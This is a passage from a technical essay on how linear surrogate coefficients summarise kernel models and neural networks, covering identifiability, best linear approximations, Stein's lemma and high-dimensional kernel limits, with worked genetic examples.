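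Crawford and colleagues say the greatest limitation of their 2015 model is that it often can't show whether the linear or the non-linear component drives a variable's association with the outcome. They suggest looking for interactions in the correlations among the posterior draws of the coefficients. This would fail in the two-unit network because both coefficients equal (w₁ − w₂)/2 in every draw. Their correlation is therefore 1 whether the weights are near (1, −1), where there is no interaction, or near (1, 1), where there is only interaction. They also suggest using the method to select variables and then testing the selected ones for pairwise interactions. This is sounder, but with weights near (1, 1) both coefficients would be close to zero, so the variables might not be selected.

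### Coefficients on the hidden features themselves

An analyst could avoid the loss by regressing **f** on the hidden features instead of the observed variables, which gives the coefficients Z†**f**. If the columns of Z are linearly independent, Z†**f** equals w and the fit is perfect. Ish-Horowicz and colleagues propose a similar approach as future work, ranking the units of an interpretable hidden layer.

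However, the same function has many sets of hidden features. For any invertible matrix A with m rows and columns,

Zw = (ZA)(A⁻¹w).

The columns of ZA are mixtures of the original hidden features. They produce the same **f** with the weights A⁻¹w, so remixing the features changes Z†**f** and leaves X†**f** alone. In the two-unit network,

x₁ + x₂ = z₁ − z₂ = 2z₁ − (z₁ + z₂).

The coefficient of z₁ is 1 if the other hidden feature is z₂ and 2 if the other is z₁ + z₂, even though z₁ has the same values in both cases. The effect size analog is (1, 1) either way, but z₁ contributes (0.5, 0.5), half the total, in the first version and the full (1, 1) in the second, because z₁ + z₂ equals 1 + x₁x₂ on the table and has zero loadings. The loading-times-weight identity therefore gives the correct total, but the share it assigns to each hidden feature depends on how the analyst writes the function.

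Such changes of features are routine in the 2015 kernel model, where the same **f** has one set of weights for the people, one for the cosines and one for the eigenvectors. Drawing new cosines also replaces every column of Z. To test how much this matters, Crawford and colleagues simulated datasets with 2,000 variables and between 500 and 1,000 observations, and ran the model 100 times on each. The variance of R², the share of outcome variance the predictions explain, was about seven millionths between runs with 500 observations and about one millionth with 1,000. The fit was therefore almost equally good in every run, even though the cosine weights in one run have no counterparts in the next. R² summarizes the fit as a whole, so this doesn't establish that each variable's coefficient was equally stable.

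Keeping an ordinary network's architecture fixed limits the ways its weights can change without affecting its predictions, but some remain. For example, doubling a rectified linear unit's input weights and bias while halving its output weight leaves the predictions unchanged. The size of an output weight therefore means little unless the unit's scale is also known.

Relabelling a hidden feature can also be non-linear. Let z = 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂, which takes the values −2, −1, 1 and 2 on the four observations. One model uses z as its hidden feature and outputs it directly, while another uses z³ and outputs its cube root. Both models make the same prediction for every input, so X†**f** is (1.5, 0.5) for both. Regressing **f** on z gives a coefficient of 1 and a perfect fit, whereas regressing it on z³ gives a coefficient of 0.26 and explains 89% of the variance.

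Multiplying the loadings by this new coefficient doesn't recover the effect size analog either. The loadings of z³ are (4.5, 3.5), and multiplying them by 0.26 gives about (1.18, 0.92). This makes the variables seem almost equally important, but the coefficient of x₁ should be three times that of x₂. The identity doesn't apply because **f** is no longer linear in the hidden feature.

### Can the data single out the right hidden features?

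If some hidden features were the true factors behind the data, an analyst would have a reason to prefer their coefficients. In *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) review work on whether data can reveal such factors, starting with factor analysis, which models the observed variables as linear mixtures of uncorrelated normal factors, plus noise. Rotating the factors and adjusting the mixture to match leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, so no amount of data can distinguish one rotation from another.

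Independent component analysis (ICA) removes this ambiguity by assuming that the factors are independent and not normally distributed. Mixtures of independent variables tend to look more normal than the variables themselves, so ICA can search for the least normal combinations. This determines the factors up to their order, sign and scale.

This doesn't extend to non-linear mixtures. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998), in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis*, show that infinitely many solutions exist if the mixing function is unrestricted. A simple construction, which Hyvärinen and colleagues trace to Darmois in 1952, explains why. For two observed variables, replace x₂ by its rank among all cases with the same x₁, expressed as a number between 0 and 1:

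g(x₁, x₂) = P(X₂ < x₂ | X₁ = x₁),

where X₁ and X₂ are the random variables and x₁ and x₂ their observed values. For continuous variables the result is evenly distributed between 0 and 1 whatever x₁ is, so it is independent of x₁. The pair (x₁, g) therefore counts as a set of independent components. But the analyst could equally start from x₂, or from some other function of both variables, and get a different pair.

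For two standard normal variables with correlation ρ, starting from x₁ yields the components x₁ and, after rescaling, x₂ − ρx₁, while starting from x₂ yields x₂ and x₁ − ρx₂. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables (2018)* points out that independence alone would allow any observed variable to count as a component, which it calls absurd. Knowing the distributions of the true factors doesn't help, because an analyst can transform each component separately to have any distribution.

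These results concern factors that generated the data. They don't make a trained network's hidden features uncertain, since anyone with the network can compute each unit's activation exactly. The uncertainty is about whether a unit represents something real outside the model, such as a biological pathway. Statistical independence among the units or good predictions from the model are not enough to show that it does.

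Hyvärinen and colleagues describe proofs that factors become identifiable if they vary over time in suitable ways, or if an observed auxiliary variable, such as the country in an international study, changes their distributions. One proof requires more known segments of data than dimensions, with enough variation between segments. According to *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis (2026)*, auxiliary variables resolve the identifiability problem. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA (2022)* gives conditions that need no auxiliary variables but restrict the mixing function, for instance by requiring it to be sparse.

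Even these methods don't determine the coefficients. The results for time series, for example, guarantee recovery of each factor only up to a monotone transformation, such as cubing. Some of the simplest models recover only the squares of the factors. In the example with z = 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂, the squares are 4, 1, 1 and 4, and regressing **f** on them gives a coefficient of zero, even though **f** equals z.

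Another option is to identify the parts of the function instead of the factors. In *Neural Decomposition*, Märtens and Yau (2020) do this for variational autoencoders, networks that compress data into a few latent variables and then reconstruct the data from them. They split the reconstruction into a constant, a separate effect of each input, and interactions. Without constraints the split is arbitrary, because a network for the interaction of two inputs can also represent the separate effect of either one. They therefore require every effect and interaction to average to zero over each of its inputs, which makes the split unique. They note that this identifies the decomposition but not the whole latent-variable model. When the inputs are observed variables, there are no latent variables to identify. On the four-observation table, the absolute value of x₁ + x₂ then splits into a constant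 of 1 and the interaction x₁x₂, regardless of which hidden units computed it.

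## What a coefficient measures when the fitted function is not linear

When observations far outnumber variables, the effect size analog has a definite meaning whatever the shape of the fitted function. Suppose the n observations are a random sample from a population, no variable is a linear combination of the others, and f stays the same as n grows. With centred variables,

X†**f** = (XᵀX/n)⁻¹(Xᵀ**f**/n).

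By the law of large numbers, XᵀX/n approaches Σ, the covariance matrix of the variables, and Xᵀ**f**/n approaches their covariances with f(x). Therefore

β̃ → Σ⁻¹Cov(x, f(x)).

These are the coefficients of the *best linear approximation* to f, the linear function (with an intercept) with the smallest average squared distance from f over the population. If an analyst retrains the black box as n grows, f isn't fixed, but the result still holds if the fitted function converges.

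*Models as Approximations I* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2014) bases a theory of regression on this quantity. It splits an outcome into its best linear approximation, a "nonlinearity" (the gap between that approximation and the outcome's true mean) and noise. A surrogate is the special case without noise, since a fitted function has only one output for each input. The paper shows that the slopes depend on the distribution of the inputs if and only if the mean is a non-linear function of the inputs. It cites White's *Using Least Squares to Approximate Unknown Regression Functions* (1980) for the same point. Two studies of the same non-linear relationship can therefore both be correct and report different slopes, if their inputs are distributed differently.

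The coefficients of a non-linear black box thus depend on both the model and the data. If a hospital computes X†**f** on its own patients for a model trained elsewhere, the coefficients may change even though the model hasn't.

### Squares and cubes

With one variable, the limit is Cov(x, f(x))/Var(x). Let f = x², where x is normal with mean m and variance 1, and write x = m + u. Then

x² = m² + 2mu + u².

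Since u² is uncorrelated with u, the slope is 2m. It is zero at m = 0, where the rising and falling halves of the parabola cancel, and 2 at m = 1.

For f(x) = x³ and x with mean zero, the least-squares slope is E[x⁴]/E[x²]. A standard normal variable gives 3/1 = 3, and a uniform variable on (−1, 1) gives (1/5)/(1/3) = 0.6. The table also lists the *average derivative*, which is f′(x) averaged over the input distribution.

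| Function | Inputs | Coefficient | Average derivative | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² | normal, mean 0, variance 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x² | normal, mean 1, variance 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.67 |
| x² | normal, mean 3, variance 1 | 6 | 6 | 0.95 |
| x³ | normal, mean 0, variance 1 | 3 | 3 | 0.60 |
| x³ | uniform on (−1, 1) | 0.6 | 1 | 0.84 |

The linear fit has higher fidelity for the cube of a uniform input than for the cube of a normal input, but the coefficient equals the average derivative only for the normal input. So we can't tell from fidelity alone whether a coefficient equals the average derivative.

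Fidelity also depends on the range of the inputs. When x has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1, the linear surrogate of x² reproduces 99.5% of the variance, because the parabola is nearly straight over such a short range. Buja and colleagues make the same point about regression models, which look better specified when the inputs cover a narrow range.

Standardizing the columns, as Crawford and colleagues do, keeps this dependence and adds another. If a variant raises f by exactly 1 per copy and a person's two copies are independent, its standardized coefficient is √(2q(1 − q)), where q is the frequency of the counted version. The coefficient is 0.71 for q = 0.5 and 0.31 for q = 0.05. Dividing it by the column's standard deviation removes the added dependence, but not the one that comes from curvature.

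### Sampling variation without noise

If f is linear, every sample gives the same coefficients. If it isn't, they vary from sample to sample even though each observation lies exactly on the function. Buja and colleagues derive the size of this variation. For one centred variable and no noise, the variance of the slope is approximately

E[η(x)²x²] / (n·Var(x)²),

where η(x) is the gap between the function and its best linear approximation. For x² with standard normal inputs, this is 10/n. A sample of 100 therefore gives a slope with a standard error of 0.32 around the true value of zero. For x³ the variance is 42/n, and the standard error is 0.65 around 3.

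The textbook formula for standard errors treats the gap as noise with the same spread everywhere. It gives 0.14 and 0.24 in these two cases, less than half the correct value in each. Buja and colleagues also show a discrepancy in real data from 505 census tracts in Los Angeles, where they regress homelessness on tract characteristics. The t-value for the share of industrial property is 2.82 with the textbook formula and 1.53 with White's "sandwich" formula, which remains valid for large samples when the relationship is non-linear. Some of that difference may come from uneven noise rather than curvature.

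The posterior distribution of the effect size analog does not include this variation, because X† stays fixed while only **f** varies between draws. The posterior is therefore appropriate for statements about the people in the study but too narrow for statements about the population they came from. *Assumption Lean Regression* (2018) argues that analysts must not treat the inputs as fixed when a linear model is only an approximation, and recommends resampling whole observations. For a surrogate, this means resampling the rows of X together with their fitted values.

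### When the coefficient is the average derivative

The normal rows of the table are instances of Stein's lemma. If x is normal with mean m and variance s², its density φ satisfies (x − m)φ(x) = −s²φ′(x). Integration by parts then gives

Cov(x, f(x)) = −s²∫f(x)φ′(x)dx = s²∫f′(x)φ(x)dx = s²E[f′(x)],

and dividing by s² shows that the slope equals the average derivative. With several jointly normal variables, Cov(x, f(x)) = ΣE[∇f(x)], where ∇f is the vector of partial derivatives. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ leaves E[∇f(x)], so every coefficient converges to the average derivative in its own variable, even if the variables are correlated.

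This is the closest the effect size analog comes to meaning "the effect of raising variable j by one unit and holding the rest constant". It describes the effect of very small changes, averaged over the population. If f(x) = x³ and x is standard normal, the average slope is 3, but the slope is 0 at x = 0 and 12 at x = 2.

The lemma also applies to local surrogates. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) uses it to show that two methods of explaining single predictions, C-LIME and SmoothGrad, agree in large samples. C-LIME, a variant of LIME, fits a linear model to a black box's outputs at normally distributed points around an input. SmoothGrad averages the black box's gradients over such points. The normality condition holds by construction because the analyst chooses the distribution of the points, but a global surrogate has to use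 the inputs in the data, which may not be normally distributed.

The 2021 paper's version of the lemma also requires f to have a derivative almost everywhere, but this condition is too weak. Take a step function that is 0 for negative x and 1 for positive x. Its derivative is zero everywhere except at the jump, but the line fitted to it under a standard normal distribution has a slope of 0.40. The lemma requires a function without jumps, so it doesn't apply to decision trees or random forests. The coefficient of such a model still exists, and is arguably more informative than an average derivative of zero.

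### How least squares weights the slopes

For one variable with any distribution, a theorem of Shlomo Yitzhaki replaces the plain average with a weighted one. Heckman and Pinto (2022), in *Revised Yitzhaki*, write it out as

slope = ∫f′(t)w(t)dt, with w(t) = E[(x − μ)·1(x > t)]/Var(x),

where μ is the mean of x and 1(x > t) is 1 for observations above t and 0 for the others. The weights are never negative, and they integrate to one. Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller (2024), in *Dynamic Causal Effects in a Nonlinear World*, add that they rise up to the mean and fall after it, and that they depend only on the distribution of x.

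For a normal variable, w is the density itself, which gives Stein's lemma again. For a uniform variable on (−1, 1),

w(t) = 0.75(1 − t²).

The density is 0.5 throughout, so least squares gives extra weight to slopes at inputs near zero and almost no weight to slopes near the ends. The cube is steepest near the ends, so its coefficient is 0.6 rather than 1.

Skewed variables shift the weight towards the long tail. If x has an exponential distribution, the top tenth of the observations accounts for 33% of the weight. Yitzhaki (1996), in *On Using Linear Regressions in Welfare Economics*, objected to linear regressions on income because their coefficients depend heavily on how high-income groups behave. Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller find a similar imbalance in two series of news about US defence spending. Both contain a large positive outlier in the third quarter of 1950, at the start of the Korean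 War, so estimates based on them mostly describe sharp military build-ups.

For each value t, the weight w(t) is the slope from regressing the indicator 1(x ≥ t) on x. Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller recommend always plotting the weights, which for a single-variable surrogate requires only the input data.

Genotypes take three values, so the relevant slopes are the two steps from 0 to 1 copy and from 1 to 2. Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller extend the theorem to such variables by joining the values of the function with straight lines. If a person's two copies are independent, the weights simplify to

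slope = (1 − q)·[f(1) − f(0)] + q·[f(2) − f(1)].

Suppose a recessive variant raises f by 1 only in people with two copies. Its coefficient per copy equals its frequency q, and the fidelity is 2q/(1 + q). The coefficient is therefore 0.5 with a fidelity of 0.67 in a population where q = 0.5, and 0.1 with a fidelity of 0.18 where q = 0.1. Having two copies has the same effect in both populations, but a geneticist comparing only the coefficients would think the variant was five times as strong in the first.

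### Other variables in the regression

With several variables, least squares in effect regresses variable j on the others first and uses only the residual. *Linear Regression in a Nonlinear World* (Kunievsky, 2025) shows that if the expected value of variable j is a linear function of the other variables, its coefficient is still a weighted average of ∂f/∂xⱼ with non-negative weights, as in Yitzhaki's theorem. Groups in which variable j varies more get more weight.

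If that expected value isn't linear, the weighted average shrinks and a bias term appears, which can be the entire coefficient. Let x₂ be standard normal and let

x₁ = x₂² − 1 + e,

where e is independent noise with variance 2. Suppose the black box has learned f = x₂² and ignores x₁ completely. The two variables are uncorrelated, so each coefficient is simply its variable's covariance with f divided by its variance. This gives 2/4 = 0.5 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. The surrogate assigns the whole effect to the variable that the model doesn't use, with a fidelity of 0.5, and a correlation matrix of the inputs would give no warning.

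Li (1997), in *Nonlinear Confounding in High-Dimensional Regression*, notes that non-linear patterns among input variables are not uncommon. Kunievsky concludes that someone who wants interpretable coefficients should worry more about how the inputs relate to one another than about how the controls relate to the outcome. This seems right for surrogates, because the analyst builds one because f is curved and so can't assume the curvature away.

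### When the direction survives

Sometimes the coefficients have the right proportions even if their size is hard to interpret. A *single-index model* depends on the variables only through one linear combination:

f(x) = g(α·x),

where g can be any curve. The gradient of f is g′(α·x)α, which always points along α. If the inputs are jointly normal, Stein's lemma gives β̃ → λα, where λ is the average of g′(α·x). A variable with twice the weight of another in α therefore gets twice the coefficient, however curved g is.

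Duan and Li (1991), in *A Bias Bound for Least Squares Linear Regression*, credit the result to Brillinger (1977, 1982). Li and Duan (1989), in *Regression Analysis Under Link Violation*, had already extended it beyond normal inputs and beyond least squares. They require that the expected value of every linear combination of the inputs, given α·x, be a linear function of α·x. Elliptically symmetric distributions, whose density contours are ellipsoids with a common centre and shape, satisfy this condition. *Functional linear and single-index models* (2022) extends the idea to inputs that are whole curves.

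Balabdaoui and Thanei (2016), in *Linear regression estimation in non-linear single index models*, give a short proof for normal inputs that doesn't need g to have a derivative. They split each variable into a multiple of α·x and a remainder. For normal inputs the remainder is independent of α·x, so it has no covariance with f. What is left is proportional to α, with

λ = Cov(g(α·x), α·x)/Var(α·x).

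This factor is non-zero for any g that only rises or only falls. It is zero if g is symmetric around the mean of α·x, as with (α·x)² and centred inputs. The coefficients are then all zero, so they give neither the direction nor the size of the effect. Balabdaoui and Thanei simulated functions that approach this case, using ten variables and g(z) = kz⁴ + z³/k. Least squares estimated the direction well when k was small and the cubic term dominated, but poorly when k was large and the symmetric quartic term dominated.

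The inputs in the earlier sigmoid example on the four-observation table don't meet the condition. The ratio of the coefficients should be 2, but it was about 3 after the sigmoid, or about 1.5 with the added constant. With jointly normal inputs, it would be 2 in both cases.

Duan and Li give a bound on the error in direction that depends on how far the inputs depart from the linearity condition, compared with the R² of the linear regression. For a surrogate, this R² is its fidelity, so the departure can be larger when fidelity is high. According to *Least squares estimation in the monotone single index model* (2016), α is also not identifiable when the inputs are discrete. In the four-observation table, 2x₁ + x₂ and 3x₁ + x₂ put the observations in the same order, and a suitable curve turns either one into the same f. So for genotypes there may be no single true direction to recover.

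Most black boxes aren't single-index models, but many of their hidden features are. A random cosine is a curve applied to ω·x, and a unit in a network's first hidden layer is a curve applied to a weighted sum of the inputs. With normal inputs, each such feature's loadings are proportional to its own input weights. For a rectified linear unit, λ is the share of inputs at which the unit is active, because its derivative is 1 when active and 0 otherwise. The coefficients of a network with one hidden layer of these units are thus

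β̃ⱼ = Σₖ wₖpₖαₖⱼ,

where αₖⱼ is the weight of variable j in unit k, pₖ is the share of inputs that activate the unit, and wₖ is its output weight. A shift in the population changes the coefficients by changing which units are active. It doesn't require any change in the network's weights.

### Interactions and the coding of variables

In the expansion of the raw product x₁x₂ given earlier, x₁ is multiplied by the mean of x₂, which is the coefficient of x₁ in the surrogate if the two variables are independent. The coefficient of one variant therefore depends on how common the other variant is. If people carry an average of 0.1 copies of the second variant in one population and 1 copy in another, the first variant's coefficient is 0.1 in one and 1 in the other, even if the first variant is equally common in both.

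The average of x₂ also depends on how the analyst codes it. For example, f could be the product of the coded values of two independent variants, each with q = 0.3.

| Coding of both variants | Mean | Coefficient of each | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| copies of the counted version (0, 1, 2) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.63 |
| copies minus one (−1, 0, 1) | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0.43 |
| copies minus their mean | 0 | 0 | 0 |
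| copies of the other version (0, 1, 2) | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.90 |

All four functions can be described as "the product of the two variants", but their coefficients range from −0.4 to 1.4. They contain the same centred product and differ in their additive terms. Someone who multiplies raw counts to simulate a purely interactive trait therefore gets a trait that is 63% additive, or 90% if the counts refer to the other version.

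If the black box's fitted values stay the same, subtracting a constant from a column of X does not change the variants' coefficients in a surrogate with an intercept, and counting the other version of a variant only reverses the sign of that variant's coefficient. The coding does matter when the surrogate includes a product column. For f = x₁x₂ in raw counts, the columns x₁, x₂ and x₁x₂ have coefficients (0, 0, 1). If the analyst centres x₁ and x₂ before multiplying them, the coefficients are (0.6, 0.6, 1). Both surrogates fit perfectly, but the coefficient of x₁ is its effect in people with no copies of the second variant when the counts are raw, and its effect at the average number of copies when they are centred.

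Retraining the black box on recoded data can also change the fitted values. With a Gaussian kernel of fixed width, they stay the same because the kernel uses only the distances between people, and shifting a column or counting the other version doesn't change those distances. Other kernels, such as polynomial ones, may give a different fit.

### Is a linear summary good enough?

Winn-Nuñez and colleagues concede that the projection picks up non-linear effects only if they correlate with linear ones, and they illustrate this with squared variables. After projecting **f** onto X, an analyst could regress the residual on the squares of the columns to get a second set of coefficients, γ. Projecting that residual onto X again would give zero, so they suggest combining the two kinds of effect as β̃² + γ². This sum could serve as a score of importance, but because it is never negative, it doesn't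 show whether a variable raises or lowers the prediction.

How much the projection misses also depends on the data here. Let u be a standardized genotype and f = u². The coefficient is then the skewness of u, which falls from 1.89 for a rare variant with allele frequency q = 0.1 to 0.62 for q = 0.3 and zero for a common variant with q = 0.5, although f is the same function of u in each case.

The statistician David Freedman raised a more general objection, asking why anyone should care about "the variance of an estimator for the wrong parameter". Buja and colleagues reply that the parameter isn't wrong but needs a different interpretation. They offer one based on pairs of observations. With one variable, the slope is a weighted average of

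(f(x) − f(x′))/(x − x′)

over all pairs, with weights proportional to (x − x′)². With several variables, the residual of variable j after regression on the others takes the place of x. In the four-observation table with f = 2x₁ + 3x₁x₂, four pairs differ in x₁. Their slopes are −1, 2, 2 and 5, which average to the coefficient of 2. This describes comparisons that the data actually contain, and it requires neither linearity nor normal inputs. Buja, Berk and colleagues (2016), in *Models as Approximations II*, extend the approach to other kinds of regression, treating the coefficients as summaries of a joint distribution and the model only as a way of choosing which summary to compute.

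Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller defend linear summaries because they preserve the sign of an effect. With one variable, the weights are never negative, so a function that rises everywhere always gets a positive slope. A more flexible summary can lose this property. For example, f(x) = −exp(−x) rises everywhere, but with standard normal inputs the derivative of its quadratic fit is 1.65(1 − x), which is negative for every x above 1. The linear slope is 1.65, the correct average derivative. With several variables, preserving the sign depends on Kunievsky's condition on the inputs, and the example with f = x₂² shows how badly a linear summary can fail without it.

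Kunievsky also argues that when the noise has constant variance, the data determine the least-squares average of the slopes more precisely than other averages in a broad class. Precision matters when an analyst estimates effects from noisy outcomes, but it is a weak reason to prefer the same weights for a surrogate, because the analyst can evaluate the black box without noise at as many inputs as the computing budget allows.

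These defences support a coefficient that the analyst reports as a linear summary, along with the population and the fidelity. For x³ with x uniform on (−1, 1), the best linear approximation has a slope of 0.6 and reproduces 84% of the variance. Saying that x has an effect of 0.6 per unit would be misleading, since the function rises at an average rate of 2.7 between 0.9 and 1. The defences are weakest for coefficients near zero. For x² with mean-zero normal inputs, the coefficient is zero because the function has no overall upward or downward trend, but an analyst who drops x for that reason discards the only variable the model uses. Checking the residuals for curvature would prevent this mistake.

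## When there are more variables than observations

In a study with 500 people and 2,000 SNPs, a linear surrogate almost always agrees perfectly with the black box on the sample. When X has full row rank, the formula for X† given earlier shows why:

XX† = XXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹ = I.

The surrogate's values XX†**f** therefore equal **f**. The same holds for any list of n numbers, including random ones, so a fidelity of 1 on the sample is no evidence that the function is linear. Crawford and colleagues justify their effect size analog by **f** ≈ Xβ̃ on the sample, but in tables this wide that approximation holds for every function.

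Centring the columns, which lowers the rank to at most n − 1, changes little. If the rank reaches n − 1,

XX† = I − 11ᵀ/n,

where 1 is a column of n ones. Multiplying **f** by this matrix subtracts its mean, so the surrogate with an intercept is again exact. Duplicate rows don't help either. Two mice with identical genotypes lower the rank by one, but any function of the genotypes has the same value for both, so the surrogate can still match it.

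In-sample fidelity can be high by chance even when p is smaller than n. With centred columns, a vector unrelated to X has an average in-sample fidelity of p/(n − 1). For 400 observations and 250 variables, as in one of the 2018 simulations, this average is 0.63.

### An irrelevant variable with the largest coefficient

Take two observations of three variables, with rows (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), and a black box that outputs 1 for both. The matrix XXᵀ has 2 on the diagonal and 1 elsewhere, so (XXᵀ)⁻¹**f** = (1/3, 1/3) and

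β̃ = Xᵀ(1/3, 1/3) = (1/3, 1/3, 2/3).

At least two simple functions produce these outputs.

| Input | x₁ + x₂ | (x₁ − x₂)² | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1), in the sample | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1, 1), in the sample | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 0), new | 2 | 0 | 2/3 |

Neither function uses x₃, but x₃ has the largest coefficient because it equals 1 in both rows and so matches the output on its own. The linear and squared functions give the same coefficients, and the surrogate predicts the wrong output for both at the new input.

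Every vector (1/3 + t, 1/3 + t, 2/3 − t) fits the sample exactly. Setting t = 2/3 gives (1, 1, 0), the correct coefficients for x₁ + x₂, but the smallest-norm rule excludes them because their sum of squares is 2, compared with 2/3 for the pseudoinverse solution. Centring the columns removes the coefficient of x₃ but doesn't solve the problem. The centred outputs are both zero, so all three coefficients are zero, and the surrogate with its intercept predicts 1 at the new input, where the functions give 2 and 0.

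### What the smallest-norm rule does to the coefficients

If the black box is exactly linear, with **f** = Xb, the effect size analog is X†Xb. This is the projection of b onto the *row space* of X, the set of all linear combinations of the n observed rows. Shen and colleagues point out that when p exceeds n, this projection is the only part of b that is identifiable from the data.

The projection usually shrinks the coefficients a great deal. The diagonal entries of X†X sum to n, so a variable keeps, on average, a fraction n/p of its own coefficient. With 500 people and 2,000 SNPs, that fraction is a quarter. The projection also spreads part of each variable's effect over the other variables. If the columns are independent and only one variable has an effect, of size 1, its projected coefficient is about 0.25 and the other 1,999 have a typical size of 0.01. If 50 variables have effects of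 size 1, the typical stray amount is about 0.07, so the 50 still stand out. With 1,000 such variables, it is 0.31, and the ranking becomes unreliable.

The ranking can therefore survive when the sizes don't. Shen and colleagues write each coefficient as a weighted inner product,

β̃ⱼ = xⱼᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹**f**,

where xⱼ is the column of variable j. If the columns are independent and standardized and p is much larger than n, XXᵀ is close to pI. The coefficient is then close to n/p times the sample covariance between the variable and **f**. So the coefficients can still contain information about individual variables, even though the in-sample fit contains none about linearity.

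The coefficients also depend on which observations are in the sample. Shen and colleagues prove that removing observations projects the coefficients onto the row space of the remaining observations. Without its second row, the three-variable example has coefficients (1/2, 0, 1/2). The coefficient of x₂ drops from 1/3 to 0, although the black box is the same.

Since a projection can't lengthen a vector, the sum of squared coefficients never falls as people join the sample, as long as the rows stay linearly independent. It rises steeply when n gets close to p. Suppose the inputs are independent standard normal variables and the non-linear part of **f** behaves like independent noise with variance σ². That part then adds, on average,

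σ²n/(p − n − 1)

to the sum of squared coefficients. For p = 2,000, this is 0.33σ² with 500 people and 19σ² with 1,900. The in-sample fidelity is 1 in both cases. Ordinary standard errors wouldn't reveal the difference either, because they rely on the residuals, which are all zero.

### Are smooth functions nearly linear in high dimension?

Crawford and colleagues also justify the surrogate by saying that a linear function can approximate a smooth non-linear one reasonably well when variables far outnumber observations. This is not true of all smooth functions. With independent standard normal inputs, the best linear approximation to x₁² has a fidelity of zero, however many other variables there are. But a kernel model can't learn every smooth function from limited data, and several theorems about what it can learn support a weaker version of the claim.

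They start from the distances between people. With p independent standard normal variables, the squared distance between two people, divided by p, has mean 2 and standard deviation √(8/p). The standard deviation is 0.57 for 25 variables but only 0.06 for 2,000. Everyone is then about equally far from everyone else, so a Gaussian kernel of suitable width operates in a narrow range where its curve is almost straight. The squared distance is

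‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² = ‖xᵢ‖² + ‖xⱼ‖² − 2xᵢ·xⱼ.

The squared lengths ‖xᵢ‖² are also nearly constant relative to p. What mainly remains is the inner product xᵢ·xⱼ, which is the linear kernel.

In *The spectrum of kernel random matrices*, El Karoui (2010) proves a version of this for the whole kernel matrix. As n and p grow in proportion, the matrix approaches the sum of a linear kernel matrix, a multiple of the identity and some simple terms that depend only on constants and the lengths. The approximation is strong enough that the leading eigenvalues agree in the limit. The proof is difficult because small errors in each of the n² entries could add up.

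For the kernel width in the 2018 paper and independent standardized variables, the main terms are

K ≈ 0.61·11ᵀ + 0.30·XXᵀ/p + 0.09·I.

With a linear kernel, a Gaussian process gives ridge regression, so here its predictions for new people are close to those of ridge regression. The last term, however, raises each person's similarity to themselves, which affects the fitted values in the sample but not the predictions for new people. The pseudoinverse converts this part of **f** into coefficients along with the rest. If p is much larger than n and the outcomes are centred, the coefficients are about 0.39/0.30, or 1.3, times the slopes of the model's predictions for new people. So even when the model is almost linear, the surrogate can have the right direction but be 30% too steep.

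A kernel whose width doesn't grow with p is a more extreme case. El Karoui shows that a Gaussian kernel matrix then tends to the identity, so each person is similar only to themselves. The fitted values are shrunken copies of the outcomes, and the model predicts its prior mean for every new person. The surrogate still matches the model exactly in the sample, but its predictions for new people vary and are unrelated to the model's.

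El Karoui assumes that the inputs are linear mixtures of independent variables with enough finite moments, that their variance is bounded in every direction, and that the kernel is smooth near the values at which it is evaluated. *The spectrum of random kernel matrices* (2012) weakens the smoothness condition. El Karoui also gives a version for other inputs, including points on a sphere, but it covers only the overall distribution of the eigenvalues.

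### How many observations a kernel model needs

*Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2019) studies the prediction error of kernel methods when the inputs are uniform on a sphere in p dimensions and the kernel depends only on the angle between two inputs. Roughly, no such method can learn more than a linear function with fewer than p² observations, or more than a quadratic one with fewer than p³. Between p and p² observations, kernel ridge regression learns only the best linear approximation to the target.

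The cube from the previous section makes a good example. Write

x₁³ = 3x₁ + (x₁³ − 3x₁).

On a high-dimensional sphere of radius √p, each coordinate is close to standard normal, so the bracketed term has almost no linear part and 3x₁ is the best linear approximation. With between p and p² observations, the kernel model learns 3x₁. Ghorbani and colleagues show that learning the bracketed term takes about p³ observations, which is 8 billion for 2,000 variables. For the 459,792 SNPs in the UK Biobank analysis by Fu and colleagues, even p² is about 211 billion, far more than the number of people alive.

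The theorem is even more restrictive when p far exceeds n, as in the 2015 paper. If n grows more slowly than p, a kernel method can learn at most a constant, so it cannot learn most of the function's linear part either.

The number of random features sets a separate limit. Ghorbani and colleagues prove that a model with fewer than about p² random features can't represent more than a linear function of such inputs, even with unlimited data. In simulations with 20 to 100 inputs, these models did no better than a constant at predicting a simple quadratic function. Crawford and colleagues use exactly p random cosines. Each has its own random phase, so the theorem doesn't apply exactly, but it suggests that their approximate kernel loses most of the non-linearity the exact kernel could represent.

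Other researchers reach similar conclusions under different assumptions. *Kernel Methods and Multi-layer Perceptrons Learn Linear Models in High Dimensions* (Sahraee-Ardakan, Emami and colleagues, 2022) shows that when inputs are independent and n and p grow in proportion, kernel methods do no better than linear models for a large class of kernels, even if a highly non-linear kernel model generated the data. *A general technique for approximating high-dimensional empirical kernel matrices* (Kaushik, Romberg and Muthukumar, 2025) studies normally distributed inputs that vary more in some directions than in others. If n grows like the effective number of dimensions to the power q, a polynomial of degree 4q/3, rounded down, is enough to approximate the kernel matrix, so a linear approximation works for q below 1.5. Researchers expect that degree q, rounded down, is enough, but have proved this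 only in special cases, such as uniform inputs on a sphere or on the corners of a hypercube.

When a surrogate matches a kernel model both on the sample and on new people, the trait may therefore be close to additive, or it may involve many interactions that the model had too little data to learn. The coefficients describe the model well in either case, because the limits of the model and the data kept it from learning much beyond a linear function. Their accuracy does not show how the trait itself works.

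### Inputs with structure

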